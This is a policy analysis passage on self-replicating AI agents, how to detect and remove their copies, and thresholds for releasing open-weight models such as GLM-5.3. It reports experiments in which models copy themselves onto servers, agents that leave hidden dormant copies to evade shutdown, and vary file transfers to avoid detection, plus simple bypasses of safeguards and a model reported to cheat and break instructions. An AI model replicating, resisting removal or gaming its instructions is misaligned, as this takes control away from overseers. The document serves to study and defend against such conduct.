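Palisade's public simulator also leaves out the search for targets. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of them, and so Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. Another twelve hours at that pace would bring the total to 169 million copies. Each copy runs on two data-centre chips, so together they would need far more chips than exist. The calculation also seems to give every copy Opus's success rate, although in the experiment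 Opus installed Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded about a quarter as often.

The formula wrongly treats removals as separate events. If all the copies share a wallet, freezing it can cut off funds to all of them at once, and one software update can fix the same vulnerability on thousands of machines. But some copies may also escape removal. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) warns that an agent that works against its pursuers may leave dormant copies on scattered devices. These copies are hard to detect, and if s is still larger than r when they become active, growth starts again. Gruetzemacher therefore wants responders to keep their restrictions in place until they have eliminated the threat.

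### Scarce chips and conspicuous files

The best reason to doubt that copies would spread faster than they could be removed is that few machines can run them. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI chips, measured by performance. Data centre owners bill for every hour of use, so they would probably notice chips running without a customer. Air and colleagues add that only a small share of the servers reachable from the internet have suitable chips.

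Stronger models are also harder to hide. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up 119 gigabytes and can be transferred in about 16 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. GLM-5.2 takes hours to transfer and usually needs several such chips to run. A replicating agent would thus have to trade off its model's capability against the number of places it could copy itself to.

Defenders can also use AI to fix the weaknesses that copies exploit, which lowers s, and to search for copies, which raises r. Gruetzemacher lists defensive AI among the mildest responses to an agent that resists control. But an agent doesn't need to beat the best defenders if enough machines belong to people who never install updates.

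For the models Palisade tested, the sceptics are more convincing. A 33 per cent success rate against undefended servers falls far short of showing that a population of copies could survive on the open internet. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, was describing the near future when he said "we're rapidly approaching the point" where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, and the trend gives his claim some support. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of runs, while Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 per cent. Qwen3.6-27B is already small enough to run on a high-end consumer graphics card, which increases the range of machines that copies could use. The experiment also predates GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

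If a harmful population of copies became established, the remaining options would be crude. Gruetzemacher's scale of responses to an agent that fights back starts with isolating particular systems, moves up to shutting down networks and denying computing power, and ends with cutting electricity. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or trying to shut down the global internet, and adds that even this might fail because some data centres have shielding. No government would take such measures against an agent that causes only modest harm, such as one that sells phone cases, so that agent could survive because removing every copy would do more harm than leaving it running.

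### Looking for agents that nobody runs

Defenders have to detect a copy before they can remove it. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in how software rents machines. Air and colleagues list other signs, such as very large file transfers and chips that are suddenly busy, but warn that ordinary AI companies produce the same signs every day. Air and colleagues' agents also moved the files in several different ways and set up each copy differently, so there was no fixed pattern to search for.

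In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked how much outsiders could detect from public traces, without help from AI companies or intelligence agencies. They rated 12 traces after 14 interviews with specialists in security, investigation and AI safety. The table gives four of these ratings, and its last column applies them to an agent that runs its own copy of the weights.

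| Trace | Feasibility | Value | If the agent runs its own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with AI that users publish | High | High | Works only if it talks to people who publish them |
| Traffic to companies that host models | Medium | High | Fails, because no such traffic exists |
| Unexpected connections or copies on other machines | Low, or high with a regulator's access | High | Works |
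| Activity around the clock at an inhuman pace | Medium | Low | Works, but is easy to mimic |

Bollinger and colleagues consider the second trace the most reliable structural trace now available, because the strongest models run at a small number of cloud companies. That is true for agents on closed models and on open-weight models too big for their operators to run themselves, but the second trace does not help with Qwen3.6-27B on a private machine. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can see less as agents move from the cloud to local hardware. The third trace would still work there, but it is hard to follow without data that hosts and network companies keep to themselves, so a legislature that wanted to use it would have to give someone access to that data.

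Finding a copy does not show who is responsible for it. A rented server whose customer is gone looks much like one whose customer is on holiday. A rule that ends rentals unless an identified person renews them would distinguish the two cases. If the server was hacked, tracing its owner leads investigators to a victim, who will probably be glad to remove the copy but can't say who sent it.

Bollinger and colleagues know of no confirmed case of an AI operating outside human control, so none of these methods has a record of success. Any figure for the rate of removal, which is half of Qu and colleagues' condition, is therefore a guess. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an automatic process repeatedly shuts down some of an agent's services, but it does so to reclaim computing resources and does not search for hidden copies. Researchers could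 measure the rate more directly by placing harmless copies on rented machines, with the hosts' consent, and timing how long the hosts' own monitoring staff take to find them.

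## GLM-5.3 and release thresholds based on autonomy

Nobody yet knows how fast defenders could find and remove copies of a harmful agent, so the choice of which models to make public matters a great deal. A release threshold is a measured level of capability above which a developer keeps a model's weights private or publishes them only under conditions. Z.ai came close to applying one in August 2026, when it held back GLM-5.3 because of the model's strong hacking ability.

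### Eleven days in August

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company said it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights, while it tested the model and strengthened its controls. Until then, only selected security partners could use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, which later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, said they knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

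Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks, so it intended some improvement, but the model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can build working attacks, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of the 869 tasks under the shorter of two time limits, while GLM-5.2 solved 29.

Z.ai said it had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring run on a host's servers, so someone who downloads the weights gets only the training. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication.

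According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the weights came out on 25 August, three days early. There appears to be no public account of what the security partners found, or of any test result that would have made Z.ai keep the weights private. Z.ai had also announced the publication date before the review ended. A release threshold has to be something a model can fail, so the delay was closer to a notice period.

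The licence contains one new control. A company that sells access to the model and has revenue of more than $10 billion in any twelve months must pass a Z.ai security review before using it commercially. This could influence the largest hosting companies, but it doesn't affect an operator who runs the model on a rented server. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, has no such clause. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times and the full model about 94,000 times.

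### Anthropic's report and the replies

On 29 September Anthropic published its own tests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could build complete attacks by itself, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could five months earlier. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The paper concluded that the release significantly increased the abilities available to malicious hackers, though it accepted that defenders could benefit too.

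The finding about ability is more important than the bypass rates. It also has support from CAISI, which twelve days earlier had judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The bypass rates matter mainly for people who use the model unaltered, because an operator with the weights could have trained the refusals away even if every simple bypass technique had failed.

Anthropic sells closed models and gains if customers distrust open ones. Z.ai does not seem to have answered the report in public, but others did. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), a digest of coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes experts who compare open models to Linux, the free operating system whose flaws a large community finds and repairs. The comparison works for accidental flaws that users want to fix, but not for a flaw that a user likes, because nobody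 can make that user install the repaired version.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given a similar warning about open-weight models in August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the threat may be smaller than such warnings imply, because Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code in the two governments' tests. But Kimi K3 is much weaker than GLM-5.3 at building attacks.

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in further testing in October, the security company Irregular saw the model complete multi-stage attacks and, in separate evaluations, violate its instructions. A model that breaks instructions to get a result is a worry for anyone relying on written limits, whether or not the task involves hacking.

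### Compute, weapons, hacking and autonomy

Z.ai's delay concerned hacking, but a release threshold can use other measures, the simplest of which is the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if it publishes the weights. The Act does not forbid publishing such a model.

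A common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. A model that uses 40 billion parameters per token, as GLM-5.2 does, would cross the EU's line after about 42 trillion tokens. Developers can work this out before training starts, and a regulator can check it without running the model.

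GLM-5.3 is far better at hacking than GLM-5.2, but the two share a base model, so a limit on training computation would treat them alike unless the later training took a large share of the total. Computation is therefore better for deciding which models to test than which to publish. Amodei proposed using it that way in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. An independent tester would examine models above a threshold for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could then block any model with unacceptable risks. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, go further and define frontier AI by capability alone, with no fixed figure for computation.

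A weapons threshold is based on how much a model helps someone make a weapon. If a model exceeds it, the developer may be able to remove the dangerous knowledge, and most customers wouldn't notice. Tests for a hacking threshold give clear results because an attack either works or doesn't. Both thresholds would catch some agents that could do great harm, but they would miss an agent that sells phone cases without end, because that requires no virology or hacking.

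Autonomy, the ability to work for a long time without help, is closer to what makes a maximizing agent effective. It is also the hardest ability to withhold, because customers pay for it. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that an outside ranking of difficult software projects put GLM-5.3 second, behind Claude Fable 5. Few users would want a version that couldn't finish a project, so a strict limit on autonomy would in practice restrict the release of good agents.

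### Where autonomy stands in the rules

In 2023, both OpenAI and Anthropic planned to respond if a model became able to replicate. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its replication threshold with a "checkpoint" for models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint led to more tests, whereas reaching the old threshold would have automatically required stronger safeguards. Anthropic also added a separate threshold for automated AI research.

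OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and listed replication and long-range autonomy as "research categories", risks that it studies but that do not by themselves trigger the framework's safeguards. AI self-improvement remained a category that triggers them.

Meta's February 2025 framework mattered especially for open weights because Meta was then publishing its best models. Under the framework, Meta would not release a model it judged high-risk, but the only risks covered were cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. An agent that could earn money and copy itself would have passed if it was poor at carrying out such attacks or developing such weapons.

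The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives more weight to autonomy. It lists loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, and includes autonomous operation and self-replication among the capabilities they should consider. Each company still decides how much autonomy is too much. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign.

Chinese organisations also test for autonomy. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* covers both self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. In November, Z.ai and Concordia AI's *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* left loss of control out of its list of risks but adopted the "red lines" of an earlier framework, which include it. Z.ai could therefore, in principle, suspend a release over loss of control, but the November framework does not explain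 how to judge when an open-weight model has crossed that line.

None of these rules names a level of autonomy at which a developer must keep its weights private.

### How to measure autonomy

Task length is the most developed measure of autonomy. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. If that length is 20 hours, the agent completes about half of the tasks that take an expert 20 hours, however long the agent itself takes. METR estimated in 2025 that this length was doubling about every seven months.

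A replication test measures a narrower and more alarming ability. Palisade's experiment showed that models can pass such a test when the servers are undefended, so a release threshold based on one would have to specify the servers' defences. If the servers were undefended, several small models that anyone can already download would exceed the threshold.

Earning is the most relevant measure for an agent that nobody subsidises. Vending Bench 2 has a model run a simulated vending machine business for a year. Z.ai reports in *GLM-5* (2026) that its earlier model GLM-5 finished with $4,432, close to Claude Opus 4.5. Real markets are harsher, and the OpenLife agent Sami earned only $50 in 58 days. A stricter test would be whether an agent can cover its costs for three months with real customers. But an unchanged model could cross that threshold if it became cheaper to run.

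Ability at AI research matters because an agent that can train models could improve a copy of itself if it had the weights. On PostTrainBench, where an agent is given a base model to train further, GLM-5.3 scored 39.8 and the best model in Z.ai's comparison scored 41.8.

A regulator would have to decide how to combine these results. If developers had to withhold a model only when it exceeded all four limits, one that earned well but couldn't replicate could still be released. If exceeding any one limit were enough, the limit on task length would probably be the first to block most good programming models. One compromise would be to run the more expensive tests of replication and earning only on models that exceed the task-length limit, and to base the decision on the results of those tests.

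### Leaving room for later gains

Open weights create a further problem, because the model that a regulator tests is not necessarily the one that people will run. Users add better scaffolds and fine-tune the model after its release. If the limit is meant to hold afterwards, the limit at release has to be lower:

limit at release = highest acceptable level ÷ largest gain expected later

Suppose a government decides that no public model should be able to complete tasks that take an expert more than 40 hours. If improvements after release might double the length of the tasks a model can complete, the limit at release has to be 20 hours. A model that tested at 25 hours would meet the 40-hour limit, but users could later bring it to 50.

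METR's trend can be used to estimate how much sooner the margin restricts publication. If the time horizon of a laboratory's models doubles every seven months, they reach 20 hours seven months before they reach 40, so the laboratory would have to stop publishing its best models seven months earlier under a 20-hour limit than under a 40-hour one.

| Largest gain expected after release | Limit at release | How much sooner the limit applies |
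|---|---|---|
| None | 40 hours | |
| 2 times | 20 hours | 7 months |
| 4 times | 10 hours | 14 months |
| 8 times | 5 hours | 21 months |

The right row is hard to choose. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, but GLM-5.2 scored 26.2 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of office automation, and GLM-5.3 scored 48.2 per cent. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved more than three times as many tasks as GLM-5.2. These scores do not convert into hours, and Z.ai has far more computing power and skilled staff than most people who download a model. But they suggest that a doubling is not an extreme assumption, at least if another laboratory builds on the weights.

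A regulator could estimate the gain by having a skilled team fine-tune the model before release and give it the best available scaffold, as OpenAI's testers did to assess gpt-oss for hacking. The regulator would still need some margin for techniques not yet invented. Under the EU's code, the margin should account for improvements made after the assessment. Z.ai and Concordia AI likewise accept that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, and they recommend judging it by what a well-resourced team could get it to do. Under their framework, developers should also test again when they change a model's training or tools. This helps with the next version, but developers still can't recall the version they have already released.

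A limit on task length would keep the most capable maximizing agents from becoming public, but many weaker ones would be well below it, whatever margin it included. METR's figure is for a single attempt, and a goal loop can make many. If an agent has a 50 per cent chance of completing a 20-hour task, and a reliable check detects each failure, five independent attempts give it a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Running an online shop also mostly involves short tasks. An agent that can manage only one-hour jobs might answer customers, reorder stock and change prices for years, because each wake-up starts a new job.

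### The July letter and mandatory tests

American companies argued about the alternatives in the summer of 2026. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models at a fraction of their cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the industry responded in July with a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight AI. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed it, and Google and OpenAI joined after first abstaining. Anthropic did not sign, and critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety as a cover to protect its business.

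Amodei answered in a post Anthropic published on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never asked for a ban, and that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses." He called instead for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, along with tighter controls on chips and on copying a rival's model by training on its outputs.

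Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its argument that open weights increase competition and give customers more control. The letter also predicted that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, but Amodei thought the opposite at least as likely. He gave the example of biology, where a model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence takes years even if all goes well. He wanted tests to settle such questions.

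Tests can show what a model can do, but not who will benefit more from it. That depends on how quickly hospitals, banks and software companies respond, which a regulator would also have to judge.

Open and closed models also shouldn't have the same limits, even if they are tested equally. In the 40-hour example, a closed provider that could monitor its customers and withdraw the model might reasonably offer it at 30 hours, while an open-weight developer would have to stop at 20. Amodei's June proposal would let the government block or reverse a dangerous release, but only a closed model's release can be reversed. Open-weight developers would see the lower limit as discrimination, and it would favour companies such as Anthropic, but the difference is justified because closed models can still be switched off after release.

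### Checks scaled to the closed frontier

Z.ai and Concordia AI want the amount of checking to depend on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that matches them would go through standard tests, and one well below them would need only light checks. Their framework then sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. The developer publishes green models, stages or restricts the release of yellow ones, and suspends the release of red ones.

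This saves small developers from expensive audits, and it is easy to justify when a better closed model is already on sale. It is less clear how to apply it to GLM-5.3, because the answer changes with the test:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitGym, shorter limit (tasks solved) | 105 | 181 | 216 |
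| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |

GLM-5.3 would need the most intensive checks under the first test, but might qualify for light ones under the second. noze points out that Z.ai does not list the two American models among those it tested itself on ExploitGym, so the gap on that benchmark is less certain. A cautious developer would go by the model's highest ranking, but a developer in a hurry could choose a lower one.

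The comparison is also of little use for judging the risk from autonomy. A provider can stop a closed agent that runs for a month, so the existence of such an agent does not make an equally capable open one harmless. For that risk, a limit stated in hours or real earnings would be more useful than one based on distance from the frontier.

### Beijing's undecided position

An agreement on thresholds would have to include China, because most of the leading open-weight models come from there. Amodei accepted that tests would have to be global and that the Chinese government would need to take part. He thought this was possible for biological weapons, which threaten China as well.

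Webster points out that Xi Jinping called for both openness and security in his July speech and ended it by asking for better measures against loss of control. But the government allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently did not consider their risks unacceptable. Officials also had reasons to favor these releases. Open models bring Chinese companies attention and investment, and put Chinese technology into products around the world. They also suit companies short of chips, because customers can run the models on their own machines.

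Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change this policy, since the state already watches domestic networks closely. A cyber threat to Chinese interests seems more likely to change it. If so, China is more likely to support a release threshold based on hacking ability than one based on autonomy, at least until an autonomous agent causes serious damage in China.

### One developer outside the agreement

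The main objection to any release threshold is that a single developer can defeat it. Copies cost almost nothing, so one public model can supply every operator in the world. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on Chinese AI, counted at least seven Chinese developers that had released powerful systems as open weights. If each of the seven independently had a 90 per cent chance of respecting a voluntary limit, the chance that all of them would do so is 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent.

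The assumption of independence is too pessimistic in one respect, because all seven are subject to the same government and would probably comply together if it imposed the limit. The objection is therefore much stronger against voluntary promises than against an agreement between states. A developer in a country outside the agreement could still refuse, though it would need enough chips to train a competitive model.

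Supporters of thresholds reply that a limit can be useful even if it only delays publication. If only one developer withholds a model, the delay lasts until another publishes something as good. In August, that delay would have differed greatly between finding flaws and building attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 83.3 per cent on CyberGym, only 1.2 points behind GLM-5.3, so the delay for finding flaws would have been short. Kimi K3 was 22 points behind GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, which suggests a longer delay for building attacks.

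Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is the best evidence that defenders can use such time. It gave the model only to selected partners from April, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 became public about four months later. Finding a flaw does not repair it, however, so the value of a delay depends on how fast the repairs follow. The two repair rates below are invented:

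| Delay before the weights are public | Flaws repaired, if half of those left are fixed every month | If half of those left are fixed every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 22% | 4% |
| 4 months | 94% | 37% |

On either assumption, Z.ai's eleven-day delay had much less effect than the months of delay before it. Those months came from the American companies' lead, and when AISI tested GLM-5.2, it found that this lead is shrinking.

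Delaying a model's release is less obviously useful against maximizing agents than against hacking. Software companies can use the delay to fix flaws before attackers get a model that finds them, but no patch can stop an agent from selling indefinitely. Defenders would have to use the time to give banks, hosts and shops ways of limiting agents, and governments are slow to introduce such controls. The US proposed in January 2024 to make cloud companies identify foreign customers, but the rule never took effect. A delay of a few months would achieve little if the controls took three years.

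A staged release could at least produce the missing evidence. While a model is available only through its developer's service, the developer can measure how long customers' agents run and, with the customers' consent, find out what the agents earn and how often people remove the agents' limits. It could publish the weights only if the results stayed below thresholds it had announced beforehand. After publication, nobody can collect such figures for agents on private machines. The trial would have to last months, because eleven days is too short to observe how an agent behaves over a season.
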